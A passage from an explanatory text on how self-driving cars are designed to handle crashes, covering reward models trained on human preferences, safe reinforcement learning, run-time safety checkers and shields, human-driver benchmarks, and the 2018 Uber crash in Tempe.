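Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, applied this approach to unavoidable crashes. Their system takes over from the ordinary driving software when braking can't prevent a collision, and chooses whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. They wrote 200 scenarios following a codebook of written rules, and kept 40 for testing. Each scenario is a list of 40 numbers, such as the car's speed and how many pedestrians are in each direction. These features match those of CARLA, a driving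 simulator, but the experiment didn't simulate any driving.

The codebook also gives a correct answer for each scenario under two ethical theories. The utilitarian answer is the action that hits the fewest pedestrians, which is staying on course in 60 scenarios, swerving left in 100 and swerving right in 40. The "Kantian" answer is always to stay on course. It is named after Immanuel Kant, who held that nobody may use another person merely as a means. Mbrice and colleagues use the Kantian answer only to check that the training works, since a program can learn it without using any information about the scenario.

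Two students with no training in ethics then looked at pairs of possible actions and chose the more ethical one in each. The reward model gives an action $A$ a score $R(A)$, and learns scores that fit these choices according to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

If two actions score 2 and 1, the formula predicts that a rater will prefer the first 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The curve has nearly the same shape as the voting system's, but here a neural network calculates the scores, so a feature can matter more in some scenarios than in others.

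A second, decision-making network then trained on the scenarios for two million steps. The reward model supplied 70% of its reward, and basic safety rules supplied the other 30%. After training, the network chose the utilitarian answer in only 42.5% of the test scenarios. When Mbrice and colleagues removed the human feedback and rewarded the network directly by the standard built into the task, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%.

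They attribute the difference to the raters rewarding heroic self-sacrifice over saving the most lives, and to the network learning this preference faithfully. They conclude that the method teaches a machine the ethics people live by, rather than ethics as philosophers define it.

The evidence suggests that the network's apparent preference for self-sacrifice simply reflects its failure to swerve left. After training on human feedback, it never swerved left in any of the 200 scenarios, although that was the correct answer in half of them, so it was wrong at least half the time, whatever the raters preferred. Mbrice and colleagues report that the network chose self-sacrifice over the utilitarian answer in about 50% of scenarios, the proportion expected from the missing left turns alone. A program that always swerved left would have scored 50% on the full set without learning anything.

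A preference for self-sacrifice would not explain why the network avoided left but still swerved right. It would not necessarily lower the score either, because the codebook's utilitarian answer counts only pedestrians. A car that sacrificed its passengers to save more pedestrians would therefore be correct. Mbrice and colleagues also mention omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful actions more harshly than harmful inaction. That could explain why the network often stayed on course, but swerving to one's own death is an action, so this explanation conflicts with self-sacrifice.

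The paper's training records suggest that the reward model failed. Its scores levelled off while the network's results by the utilitarian standard kept getting worse, which a graph caption attributes to overfitting to noise in the human preferences. Overfitting means learning accidents of the data instead of a general pattern, so this explanation is hard to reconcile with the claim that the network learned the raters' values faithfully. The paper does not report how many comparisons the raters made, how often they agreed, or how well the reward model predicted comparisons it had not seen. The last would be the most direct test of whether it had learned their preferences.

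The two headline scores are also not directly comparable. A score of 42.5% is 17 correct answers out of 40, which is compatible with a true rate of about 29% to 58%. But no number of correct answers gives 90.3% on the 40 cases, the 160 training scenarios or all 200. That score may be an average over many training decisions, and a peak during training is usually higher than a final test score. The gap is probably still real, since the network without human feedback used all three actions in sensible proportions. But it was rewarded by the same standard that set the correct answers, so its success mainly shows that a network can learn a rule when it is rewarded for following it.

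Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that two raters are very few and that their finding may apply only to this pair. More raters would help, but a simpler test would be to mirror every scenario, swapping left and right, then collect comparisons and train again. A moral preference would carry over to the mirrored scenarios, but if the network still did not swerve left, it would have a fault unrelated to ethics.

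### From what people choose to what a car should do

Even a perfect reward model would only predict which option its raters would pick. In Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys, people's answers depended heavily on whether they were asked what is moral or what they would buy. A model trained on the moral judgements would learn to sacrifice a passenger to save ten pedestrians, while one trained on the buying preferences would learn to protect the passenger. Both models would be accurate, and the designer could not decide which to install by collecting more data of either kind.

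*Machine Ethics* objects to the whole approach because ethics does not consist in imitating the majority. Parents would be outraged if a government made schools teach children that they must do as most people do, because moral education is supposed to teach them to question the majority. The objection works against treating the Moral Machine's results as correct answers, but it is less effective against Noothigattu and colleagues, who claim only that some decision procedure is necessary and that experts have not agreed on a better one. They add, following Conitzer and others, that combining many people's views may remove individual moral mistakes.

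A designer could keep only the respectable preferences, much as Awad and colleagues singled out three of the nine. But they chose those three for their strength, and in some regions other preferences are about as strong. Keeping the preference for saving more lives and dropping the one for high social status, regardless of their strength, requires a moral principle that did not come from the data. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* makes a similar selection openly. It scores the answers of 51,122 Moral Machine visitors by how often they followed various ethical theories, and ignores sex, fitness and social status because the theories don't distinguish between people on those grounds.

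The *CREP* article proposes using public attitudes as one input to a deliberation, alongside ethical theories, with each revised in light of the others. *Goodness behind a wheel* describes a similar "hybrid" method, which combines ordinary people's intuitions with expert judgement. Both methods seem better than a direct vote, although their results depend on who deliberates and when they stop revising.

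The public's answers are probably most useful where principles have excluded the unacceptable options and left a question of degree, such as how much extra risk a passenger should accept to give a cyclist more room. The Moral Machine could not measure this because all its outcomes were certain. Geisslinger's much smaller survey came closer because its questions involved probabilities.

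## Learning from simulated crashes and recorded driving

Even if a car could score every outcome perfectly, it would still need to know how to brake and steer to reach the better one. A program can learn this by practising on crashes, but ordinary driving includes very few. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the areas where it operates have an injury crash about every 265,000 miles, or some 8,800 hours of driving at 30 mph. If a recording of those hours had ten data points a second, only 20 of its roughly 318 million points would cover the last two seconds before the crash, and a program could get all 20 wrong with almost no effect on its average accuracy.

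Recorded driving contains few crashes, so developers simulate them or repeat the recorded ones in the training data far more often than they happened. Either way, somebody has to decide which crashes to include.

### Imitating human drivers

The simplest way to learn from recordings is to copy them. The developer pairs each recorded situation $s_i$ with the action $a_i$ that the driver took, such as a steering angle, and trains a network $\pi$ to make the average squared error as small as possible:

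$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(a_i - \pi(s_i)\big)^2$$

Training a network to copy recorded driving works well for staying in a lane, because most drivers do much the same thing, but drivers react differently in emergencies. Suppose half the drivers who meet an obstacle swerve two metres to the left and half swerve two metres to the right. Not swerving gives the smallest average squared error, so the network drives straight into the obstacle. Designers can avoid this by letting the network output several trajectories with a probability for each, but it then needs enough examples of every manoeuvre.

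The formula also doesn't account for whom the driver endangered. If a driver escapes an oncoming van by forcing a cyclist off the road, the formula treats the recording as a correct answer and penalizes a network that brakes in its lane. Training on such recordings could teach a car the self-protective reflexes that worried Goodall. A developer could delete them, but that would leave even fewer emergencies to learn from.

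A car that learns by imitating human drivers will also copy their failures. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) discusses a driving-simulator experiment at the University of Leeds in which an oncoming vehicle suddenly steered towards the participant's lane. When it crossed at a steep angle, most participants escaped by steering towards the opposite lane. When it only partly entered their lane, they typically steered towards the shoulder. At an angle in between, most participants crashed, so a car that imitated them perfectly would usually crash too.

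Current networks may not even accurately imitate how people drive in emergencies. Schumann and colleagues tested ADAPT, a leading network trained on recorded traffic to predict trajectories, on the Leeds scenarios, and its predictions matched the participants' behaviour poorly. They suspect that its training objective was too simple and that its data contained too few critical situations. They tested only one network in one type of conflict, but they found little other research on such networks in near-collisions.

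### Reinforcement learning with a cost limit

Reinforcement learning does not need good examples, because the program can learn by crashing in a simulator as often as necessary. The designer still has to define the reward, and if it covers both progress and safety, she has to decide how much progress justifies a given risk.

Safe reinforcement learning keeps the two apart. The program earns reward for driving well, incurs a separate cost for creating danger, and must keep the expected cost within a limit $\eta$:

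$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}C_t\right]\le \eta$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, which maps what the car senses to what it does, $J$ is the expected total reward, and $C_t$ is the cost at time $t$. The factor $\gamma$, usually just below 1, makes later costs count slightly less. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over everything that might happen.

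To enforce the limit, the training program uses a multiplier $\lambda$, which acts as a price on excess cost:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\big[J(\pi)-\lambda\,(D(\pi)-\eta)\big]$$

While the cost is above the limit, training raises $\lambda$. When the cost falls below it, training lowers $\lambda$ again, though never below zero.

Suppose a fast policy has a reward of 10 and a cost of 1.2, a cautious one has a reward of 8 and a cost of 0.5, and the cost limit is 0.6. With $\lambda = 1$, the fast policy scores higher, at 10 − 0.6 = 9.4 against 8 + 0.1 = 8.1. But it exceeds the cost limit, so $\lambda$ rises. At $\lambda = 5$, the fast policy scores 7.0 and the cautious one 8.5. The cautious policy scores higher once $\lambda$ exceeds about 2.9.

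The multiplier plays the same role as the penalty $W$ for crossing the centre line in a rule-based planner, except that training sets the multiplier and the designer sets only the limit. A limit is easier to debate in public than a penalty, provided that people can understand its units. But if more dangerous driving earns more reward, training tends to settle near the limit rather than well below it.

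### How EthicAR works

In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) used this method to train EthicAR, a two-level system, at the Technical University of Dresden.

The upper level is a neural network with a memory of the last few moments. It receives the car's own speed and position on the road, the next two points on its route, and the relative positions and speeds of the eight nearest vehicles and up to four pedestrians or cyclists. It outputs a target position across the road's width, a target speed, and a time of up to two seconds in which to reach them. The lower level is conventional software that draws a smooth curve to the target and uses two standard controllers to accelerate and steer the car along it.

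The reward favours speed, progress and a smooth ride. Reaching the destination earns 25 points. Hitting another vehicle loses 10, and hitting a pedestrian or cyclist loses 15. Leaving the road also loses 15, so on these penalties alone it is as bad as hitting a pedestrian and worse than hitting another vehicle.

The separate cost sets the car's ethical priorities. In "ethical" mode, it combines the Munich planner's total-risk, equality and worst-case costs with equal weights. In "selfish" mode, it counts only the risk to the car itself. The equal weighting keeps a fault of the Munich formula, which can reward the car for increasing the risk to the safest person even when this helps no one else.

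To estimate the probability of a collision, the program first checks whether the car's outline would overlap the predicted outline of the other road user. If it wouldn't, the probability is zero. If it would, the probability is

$$P = e^{-D^2/2}$$

where $D$ is the distance between the two centres, measured in units of the prediction's uncertainty. Suppose the car is 1.8 metres wide and is passing a cyclist who is 0.6 metres wide, with an uncertainty of half a metre. If their centres are 1.1 metres apart, the outlines overlap by 10 centimetres and the formula gives 9%. If they are 1.3 metres apart, there is a gap of 10 centimetres and the probability drops to zero. The formula therefore gives the car little reason to leave a cyclist more than a hair's breadth of room, although leaving room is one of the everyday choices that matter most.

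A network predicts how other vehicles will move. For pedestrians and cyclists, Li and Okhrin instead used the paths these people took in the recordings, with random noise added. EthicAR does not receive these paths while driving, but the objective it is trained to minimise and the risk score used to evaluate it both depend on where each pedestrian will go. The method also assumes that nobody changes course because of the car, since otherwise the recorded path would be wrong. Li and Okhrin name predicting the movements of pedestrians and cyclists, rather than taking them from recordings, as a next step.

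### Replaying rare dangers

Reinforcement learning programs often store past moments and train on random samples of them. In EthicAR's training, the cost was close to zero at most moments and spiked occasionally, so random samples would mostly have missed the dangerous moments.

Li and Okhrin instead replayed a moment more often the more wrong the network had been about it. The network has one error for reward and one for cost, each the gap between what it predicted and what followed, and the larger of the two gets more weight. If the memory contains 999 moments with an error of 0.01 and one near-crash with an error of 5, and the chance of replay is proportional to the error, the near-crash makes up a third of the samples instead of one in a thousand. Once the network has learned to predict the danger, the error shrinks and the near-crash is replayed less often.

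Extra replays would distort the averages, so the program also reduces the effect of each one, and this correction is complete by the end of training. Replay helps the network learn about rare dangers, but the cost and the limit determine how much a crash counts.

### What EthicAR achieved

The training data were 1,300 scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, which contains recordings from six American cities, replayed in a simulator called MetaDrive. Each version trained for 1.5 million steps of a tenth of a second, equivalent to about 42 hours of driving, and then drove through 75 scenes that it had not seen before. These are the average risks, with a cost limit of 0.6 for the versions that had a limit:

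| Version | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
|---|---|---|
| EthicAR, ethical | 0.071 | 0.029 |
| EthicAR, selfish | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Ethical, without the special replay | 0.165 | 0.049 |
| Ethical, without memory | 0.213 | 0.046 |
| Ethical cost subtracted from the reward, no limit | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| Reward only | 0.398 | 0.082 |

The ethical version of EthicAR put others at 82% less risk than the version trained on reward alone. The replay and the memory both seem to matter, because removing either more than doubled the risk to others. When the cost limit in training was 1.0, only the full system stayed within it.

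Tightening the limit from 1.0 to 0.75 and then 0.6 lowered the ethical version's risk to others from 0.099 to 0.088 and then 0.071. The selfish version's risk to others rose from 0.119 to 0.157 before falling to 0.099, although Li and Okhrin write that it improved in the same way as the ethical version.

They also find it striking that the ethical car was safer for itself than the selfish one, and conclude that considerate driving benefits the driver. The ethical car was safer for itself at the two tighter limits but not at 1.0, where its own risk was 0.031 and the selfish car's was 0.025. The difference at the tighter limits may come from how the two modes measure cost. The ethical cost includes everyone's risks and the worst harm, so the same limit probably makes the ethical car drive more cautiously. A fairer test would compare the two at the same average speed or the same rate of completed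 trips.

In one scene, on a narrow road with a queue of oncoming traffic, the reward-only car overtook a cyclist with very little room. The versions without replay or memory took similar risks, but EthicAR stayed behind the cyclist. In another scene, a car turned right into the self-driving car's path without giving way. The reward-only version and the one without replay both crashed, while EthicAR gave up its right of way.

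The main weakness of the results is that the same formula both trained and graded EthicAR. A car can score well by avoiding what the formula counts as risk, whether or not it would injure fewer people. A later version of the paper, *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (Li and Okhrin, 2025), adds a different measure and reports 25% to 45% fewer conflicts at matched success rates, across two benchmarks and five random seeds. Measures of comfort stayed within 5%. The new title drops the phrase "moral reasoning", which is an improvement because the network minimises a cost function and does not reason about morals.

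In the four scenes that Li and Okhrin analyse in detail, EthicAR slowed down or kept its distance early enough to avoid a collision, so it never had to choose between collisions. This fits Himmelreich's view that the hard questions arise in ordinary driving, but it doesn't show what EthicAR would do on Goodall's bridge.

### Why a limit on the average is not a guarantee

The limit in safe reinforcement learning applies to the expected cost. If one journey in 1,000 has a cost of 1, because somebody dies, and the rest are harmless, the average cost is 0.001, the same as if every journey had a cost of 0.001 for, say, a slightly close pass. Both policies meet a limit of 0.001, but a fleet that made a million journeys a day under the first would kill a thousand people a day.

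A test of ordinary size would probably miss the problem. If one journey in a thousand ends in a death, there is a 93% chance that 75 test journeys will include none. The estimated average would then be zero, and in training, a run of journeys without a death would not raise $\lambda$.

The designer could instead limit the average cost of the worst 0.1% of journeys. That average is 1 for the first policy and 0.001 for the second, so a limit could rule out the first and allow the second. But estimating it accurately takes many more simulated crashes, and because it is still an average, limiting it doesn't forbid a particular manoeuvre in every case. For that, the designer needs a rule that can override the learned policy.

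### Making crashes to learn from

Developers can write dangerous scenarios by hand, as Mbrice and colleagues did for their 200 dilemmas, or reconstruct real crashes. They can also alter a recording of ordinary driving, for example by making the car in front brake harder. Some programs automate this by searching for changes that make the self-driving car crash. The search finds weaknesses efficiently, but it also produces crashes that no driver could avoid and behaviour that no real person would show.

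Making dangers more common in training than on real roads can change which policy is best. Suppose one in 10,000 people waiting at a kerb steps into the road without looking. Braking for somebody carries a penalty of 1, for lost time and discomfort, and hitting somebody carries a penalty of 1,000. On a real road, driving on has an expected penalty of 0.1, so by these numbers the car should not brake. If half the people in the training scenarios step out, driving on has an expected penalty of 500, and the car learns to brake for everyone at the kerb. The designer can correct for this by weighting each scenario by how often it really happens, but nobody knows the true frequency of rare situations very well.

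It is also hard to make simulated people behave realistically. In a replayed recording, pedestrians follow fixed paths, so if the simulated car stops in a pedestrian's path, the pedestrian will walk into the side of it. Researchers can't put real pedestrians in danger to study their reactions, but they can use virtual reality. *Evaluating a VR System for Collecting Safety-Critical Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2023) describes a trial with 62 people, whose questionnaire answers suggested that they responded to the virtual vehicles much as they would to real ones.

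Simulated pedestrians can be trained too. In a doctoral thesis, Wang (2026) uses reinforcement learning to simulate pedestrians who see imperfectly and for whom walking faster takes effort. Like real people, they decide whether to cross based on an approaching vehicle's speed as well as how soon it will arrive. In a later study in the thesis, the pedestrians and vehicles learn to adapt to each other. A car trained with such pedestrians could at least learn that its own movements affect what they do.

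### From the simulator to the road

Li and Okhrin tested EthicAR only in simulation and assumed that the car perceives everything around it correctly. *Pedestrian Motion Prediction Evaluation for Urban Autonomous Driving* explains that a moving car has to predict from raw and sometimes mistaken detections, whereas people clean the standard datasets by hand. A wrong prediction changes the car's path, pedestrians respond to the new path, and the situation soon differs from anything in the dataset. Researchers call this the dynamics gap, and it is likely to be widest just before a crash, when everyone is reacting to everyone else.

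Nobody can close the gap by staging real crashes with people in them, and crash statistics from the road are too coarse to show how well a car handles emergencies. Waymo's low crash rate, for example, could come from skilful emergency manoeuvres or from careful driving that made them unnecessary.

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026) places Waymo's software in simulated reconstructions of real fatal collisions to examine how well it responds once a conflict has begun. It compares the software's responses with those of a modelled human driver who is non-impaired and has eyes on the conflict (NIEON).

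### The Reference Driver

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced the Reference Driver, a more complete model than NIEON, which it developed with Delft University of Technology. NIEON estimates mainly when a person would react, while the Reference Driver also simulates whether the person would brake, swerve or do both. Waymo describes it as a benchmark for a careful and competent human driver, and uses it to judge how well its cars avoid crashes, not to drive them. Schumann and colleagues, who published the model in *Nature Communications*, aimed to represent human behaviour, including its delays and mistakes, rather than to design a controller.

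The model rests on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which people act so as to avoid surprise. A driver expects to make progress, stay in her lane and not crash. The model repeats the following steps:

1. It estimates the other vehicle's distance and speed from how large the vehicle looks and how fast it appears to grow. It can't detect growth below a certain threshold.
2. It generates many possible futures for the other vehicle, mostly ones in which that vehicle obeys the rules of the road. Once the vehicle breaks a rule, the model includes more futures in which it goes on breaking it.
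3. It calculates how badly the current plan fits the driver's preferences, and adds this "surprise" to a running total.
4. When the total reaches a threshold, it samples a limited number of new plans and picks the best one it finds.

In one simulated run at 54 km/h, the vehicle ahead braked suddenly. The simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to detect this, another 0.6 to build up enough surprise, and 0.2 to move its foot to the brake pedal. In those 1.4 seconds the car travelled 21 metres. A self-driving car that copied this delay would lose the faster reactions that are one of its main advantages.

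Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model's settings by hand to fit human behaviour when a vehicle ahead brakes and when an oncoming one swerves across. They then tested it, without further adjustment, on a Canadian simulator experiment in which a car turned right at a red light into the participant's path. The model's typical reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the participants'. Like the participants, the model avoided most collisions when the other car had first stopped at the line, but often crashed when that car had not stopped.

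At the intermediate angle in the Leeds experiment, the model crashed in 82.3% of runs. This fell to 51.6% when the researchers had it evaluate ten times as many plans. A version that predicted a single future for the other vehicle, with no uncertainty, avoided every collision in the Leeds and Canadian scenarios. This does not make it a better driver, because it swerved early by treating its prediction as certain, and the prediction happened to be correct in these scenarios. If the oncoming driver had steered back into his own lane, the same swerve could have caused a crash. Tests of self-driving cars against reconstructed crashes should therefore also include versions in which the other driver acts differently.

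The phrase "careful and competent" deserves some caution, even though British law uses it too, because Schumann and colleagues fitted the model to ordinary drivers without selecting the careful ones. The model is never distracted, unlike some of the Canadian participants. About a tenth of the participants in that study crashed in the harder scenario without any visible reaction. Otherwise the model has human limits, and a self-driving car that crashed in half of the intermediate Leeds runs would clearly outperform it. The benchmark is fair as a minimum, but software with faster reactions should do better.

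Waymo is discussing such models with regulators and standards bodies. It has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can check the benchmark rather than rely on Waymo's own assessment. The published tests cover only conflicts with one other vehicle that does not react. Schumann and colleagues acknowledge that the model still lacks a realistic way to perceive someone moving sideways into the road, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. Its preferences also measure a collision's severity by impact speed, regardless of who is hurt. Once the model can perceive the child between the parked vans as a person would, it could therefore help show whether a car braked soon enough for her, but not whether the car should have swerved into the oncoming driver to save her.

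## Joining rules and learned models

Training can make dangerous manoeuvres rare, but a designer who wants to forbid one outright needs a rule that still applies on the road. A hybrid system uses both, so that hand-written rules and a learned model each shape the decision. There are four main ways to combine them:

| Design | What happens, in order |
|---|---|
| Veto | A network proposes a trajectory, and a checker accepts it or substitutes a safe one |
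| Training cost | Rules penalise bad driving in the simulator, and the network then drives alone |
| Rules first | Rules eliminate or rank the possible trajectories, and a network chooses where they express no preference |
| Learned prediction | A network predicts where other people will go, and a hand-written planner chooses the trajectory |

Suppose the rule is to leave a cyclist at least 1.5 metres of room when overtaking. Under the veto design, if the network outputs a plan to pass at 1.2 metres, the checker rejects it and the car stays behind the cyclist. No plan that breaks the rule reaches the steering, however badly the network was trained. This guarantee depends on the checker having the cyclist's correct position and always having a permitted plan to substitute.

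A training penalty takes points from the network in the simulator whenever the car passes too close, so the network usually learns to leave more room. EthicAR uses this method. However, nothing checks the gap on the road, so training can at best achieve a low average rate of violations, and only if real traffic resembles the simulated traffic.

The rules-first design is Goodall's Phase 2. The rules eliminate every trajectory that passes too close, and the network might then choose whether to overtake now or wait. The network can never reverse a preference set by the rules, but this guarantee applies only to what the rules cover. Goodall cites a similar idea, Thomas Powers's adaptive incrementalism. Powers thought that people know too little about ethics and computer engineering to build a complete moral system at once.

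With learned prediction, as in the Geisslinger planner, the car measures the 1.5 metres from where the network expects the cyclist to be. An investigator can recalculate the decision afterwards and confirm that the planner followed its rules. But the planner can follow its rules and still leave a real gap of only half a metre if the network fails to predict that the cyclist will swerve around a pothole.

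### Checking every plan while driving

The most developed veto system comes from the Technical University of Munich, where Christian Pek, Stefanie Manzinger, Markus Koschi and Matthias Althoff published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020. According to TUM's *The accident preventers* (2020), the software looks three to six seconds ahead and allows the car to follow a route only if it has also found an emergency manoeuvre. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, explain how such a check works:

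1. Any planner, learned or hand-written, proposes a trajectory based on what other people will most likely do.
2. The checker calculates every place that each road user could legally and physically reach at each moment. It uses simplified models that can move more freely than real cars and pedestrians, so that the calculation is fast but leaves out no real movement.
3. It finds the last point on the proposed trajectory from which the car can still be sure of reaching safety.
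4. From that point, it plans a fallback trajectory that avoids all the places others could reach. The fallback must end in a state that can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still where stopping is allowed.
5. If it finds a fallback, the car may follow the proposed trajectory as far as that point. If not, the car keeps to its previous plan, including the fallback it has already checked.

The proof is by induction. The car starts parked, which is safe. In every later cycle it either adopts a new plan with a checked fallback or continues with an old one, so if it is safe in one cycle, it is safe in the next. The proof does not depend on how the planner works, so it is useful when the planner is a neural network that nobody can inspect.

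The fallback brakes if braking is enough and otherwise tries to swerve. For a stationary obstacle, the distances needed are

$$d_{\text{brake}} = \frac{v^2}{2b}+v\delta,\qquad d_{\text{swerve}} = v\left(\sqrt{\frac{2w}{a}}+\delta\right)$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $b$ its braking, $a$ its sideways acceleration, $w$ the distance it must move sideways and $\delta$ its reaction time. Pek and Althoff's tests allowed braking of 4 m/s² and sideways acceleration of 8 m/s², with lanes 3.5 metres wide and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. At 12.5 m/s (45 km/h), the car then needs 23 metres to brake but only 15 to swerve. If it could brake at 8 m/s², it would need less than 14 metres, and braking would be the better last resort. The proof holds for either value, but the choice affects whether the car stays in its lane.

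### What the tests found

Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW and report that the car remained safe in all of them. In one, they replaced the planner with a deliberately unsafe one that set random speeds and weaved from side to side. When this planner accelerated towards a foam car, the checker took over and stopped the BMW just in front of it. In other experiments, the car swerved onto the shoulder when a simulated vehicle cut in and braked, and into the next lane to avoid a foam pedestrian. The calculations took 13 to 26 milliseconds in these three examples, fast enough for a planner that updates many times a second.

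Because these experiments used simple scenes, Pek and Althoff also recorded four drives between two BMW sites in the Munich area, in ordinary afternoon traffic. They later ran the checker on the recordings, treating the human driver's actions as the proposed plans. On the drive with the most interventions, the checker approved 6,056 of 6,157 plans.

In a manual analysis, about half of the 101 rejections were justified, mostly because the driver was too close to the vehicle ahead. The other 54 or so were false alarms. In many of these, the checker did not include right-of-way rules, so it allowed for an oncoming driver turning across the car's path. At the average rate of checking, the false alarms add up to about 12 seconds of a 23-minute drive. The longest would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%.

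This is good evidence that the method need not make a car unbearably cautious, but weaker evidence about accidents, because the recorded drives could not show how other people would have responded to the car's fallback manoeuvres. The proof also assumes that the sensors detect every obstacle as soon as it comes into view.

### When other people break the law

The checker guarantees that the car will not cause a collision while other people drive and walk legally. It can't prevent a truck from running into the back of a stationary car. Pek and Althoff say that after such a crash, the car's maker could prove that somebody else had broken traffic rules.

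Once someone breaks a rule, the prediction software can stop assuming that he or she will obey it. But the car's current fallback was planned on that assumption, and there may be no time to find another. In that case, the car carries out the old fallback. It does not compare the possible collisions or take into account who would be hurt, so the system has no crash policy beyond its last safe plan.

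The checker also relies on assumed physical limits. In the published tests, the top speed for pedestrians was 2 m/s, a fast walk. A child running out between parked vans may be faster, and the car can't see her until she emerges. Engineers can program the checker to treat every blind spot as hiding a pedestrian, as some researchers do, and can raise the top speed for these hidden pedestrians. But a car that allowed for a sprinting child behind every van would have to drive very slowly on most residential streets. Somebody must therefore decide which possibilities to ignore, and this is a judgement about acceptable risk even though it appears in the software as a parameter of a proof.

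### Shields for learned policies

In reinforcement learning, a run-time checker of this kind is called a shield. Suppose the learned policy outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s², but the shield can verify only accelerations up to 0.5 m/s². The shield can reduce the command to 0.5 m/s² or replace it with a braking manoeuvre it has already checked. If the policy selects from a short list of actions, the shield can remove the unsafe ones beforehand.

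Using the shield during training lets the program explore without crashing, but the program may learn to propose reckless actions because the shield always corrects them. A small penalty for each correction discourages this. If the designer adds the shield only after training, the program may end up in situations it never practised, such as being stopped halfway through a merge. It therefore seems best to train with both the shield and the penalty, then keep the shield's veto active on the road.

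A shield that allows for every legal action by other road users can still reject a lot of reasonable driving. In 2025, researchers proposed a monitor that takes its forecasts from a learned predictor instead. It draws a region around each vehicle's predicted positions and sets the region's size with a statistical method called conformal prediction. Roughly, the designer compares old predictions with what the vehicles then did, and enlarges the regions until they contain the true path in, say, 99% of cases. During driving, the monitor also tracks the predictor's accuracy and becomes more conservative when predictions are poor.

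The Munich checker's result is certain if other road users obey the law, whereas the newer monitor's is highly probable if today's traffic resembles its calibration data. The newer assumption is probably more realistic, because that data can include people who break the law. But even with a 99% guarantee, a car that checks its plan 4.5 times a second makes about 16,000 checks an hour, and its regions would miss the true path in about 160 of them. Most misses would be harmless because nothing would be close to the car. However, the 99% is an average over all traffic, and the misses could be concentrated in the rare situations that lead to crashes.

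### The bus under each design

The four designs can produce different crashes on Goodall's bridge, where an oncoming bus has drifted into the car's lane. The harms and probabilities below are invented and come from the original example.

| Design | Rules used | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Every plan needs a lawful fallback | Brakes in its lane and probably hits the bus head-on |
| Training cost | 15 points for leaving the road, 10 for hitting a vehicle | Tries to squeeze past |
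| Rules first | Avoid a probable death, then ask the network | Hits the bus head-on or tries to squeeze past |
| Learned prediction | Minimise total harm, including to the bus passengers | Drives off the bridge |

Under the veto design, the checker last approved a fallback while the bus was still in its own lane, and that fallback was probably to brake in a straight line. After the bus crosses over, the checker can't approve squeezing past, because the bus might move further across. So the car brakes, which at least makes the collision less severe.

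The penalties in the second row come from EthicAR. Since the bus has a 90% chance of staying where it is, squeezing past has an expected penalty of 9, compared with 10 for hitting the bus head-on and 15 for leaving the bridge. The penalties don't reflect that the off-centre crash would be worse for the occupant. A network that had learned them perfectly would still try to squeeze past, and one that had never been trained on bridges might do something else.

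Under the rules-first design, the rules exclude only driving off the bridge, so the network chooses between the other two options. If the people who scored its training examples valued the 10% chance that nobody would be hurt, the car will probably squeeze past. If they cared more about the likely injuries, the car will hit the bus head-on.

With learned prediction, the car leaves the bridge because that does the least total harm, as in the original example. But if the network put the chance that the bus would stay in the car's lane at 60% instead of 90%, the total harm from squeezing past would be 0.84, less than the 0.90 for leaving the bridge, so the car would squeeze past. The decision changes at about 64%. A modest prediction error could therefore determine whether the car leaves the bridge, even when the planner follows its formula exactly.

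Some of these differences come from the rules in the table, not the designs. If the network in the second row had been trained on total harm, it too would aim to leave the bridge. The manufacturer could then adjust the formula and retrain the network, but could not be sure that the retrained network would follow the new formula in this situation. With a hand-written planner, a change to the formula takes effect immediately.

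### Uber in Tempe

In two well-documented crashes, the driving software followed its fixed rules as written but had wrong information about the car's surroundings. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and a human operator was supposed to be monitoring the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the software's decisions in a 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

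The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then changed its classification several times, between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time, one rule made it ignore her earlier positions when predicting her path, and another made it base the prediction on the new classification. It predicted that an unknown object would stay still and that a bicycle in a traffic lane would usually continue along it. The software therefore kept losing the evidence that she was steadily crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

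The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but a programmed delay held back hard braking for one second. Uber had included the delay because false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason. During that second, either the software was supposed to check the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over. The operator had been looking at her phone. The Board gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor.

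After the delay, another rule allowed maximum braking only if it could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, the car would only sound an alarm and begin to slow gradually. The software was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

That last rule was a crash policy, and a much worse one than Goodall's default of braking and evading. If the car had braked at the system's maximum of 7 m/s² from the start of the delay, and the brakes had responded instantly, the impact speed would have been under 20 mph. There was no ethical dilemma, because nobody else needed to be put at risk.

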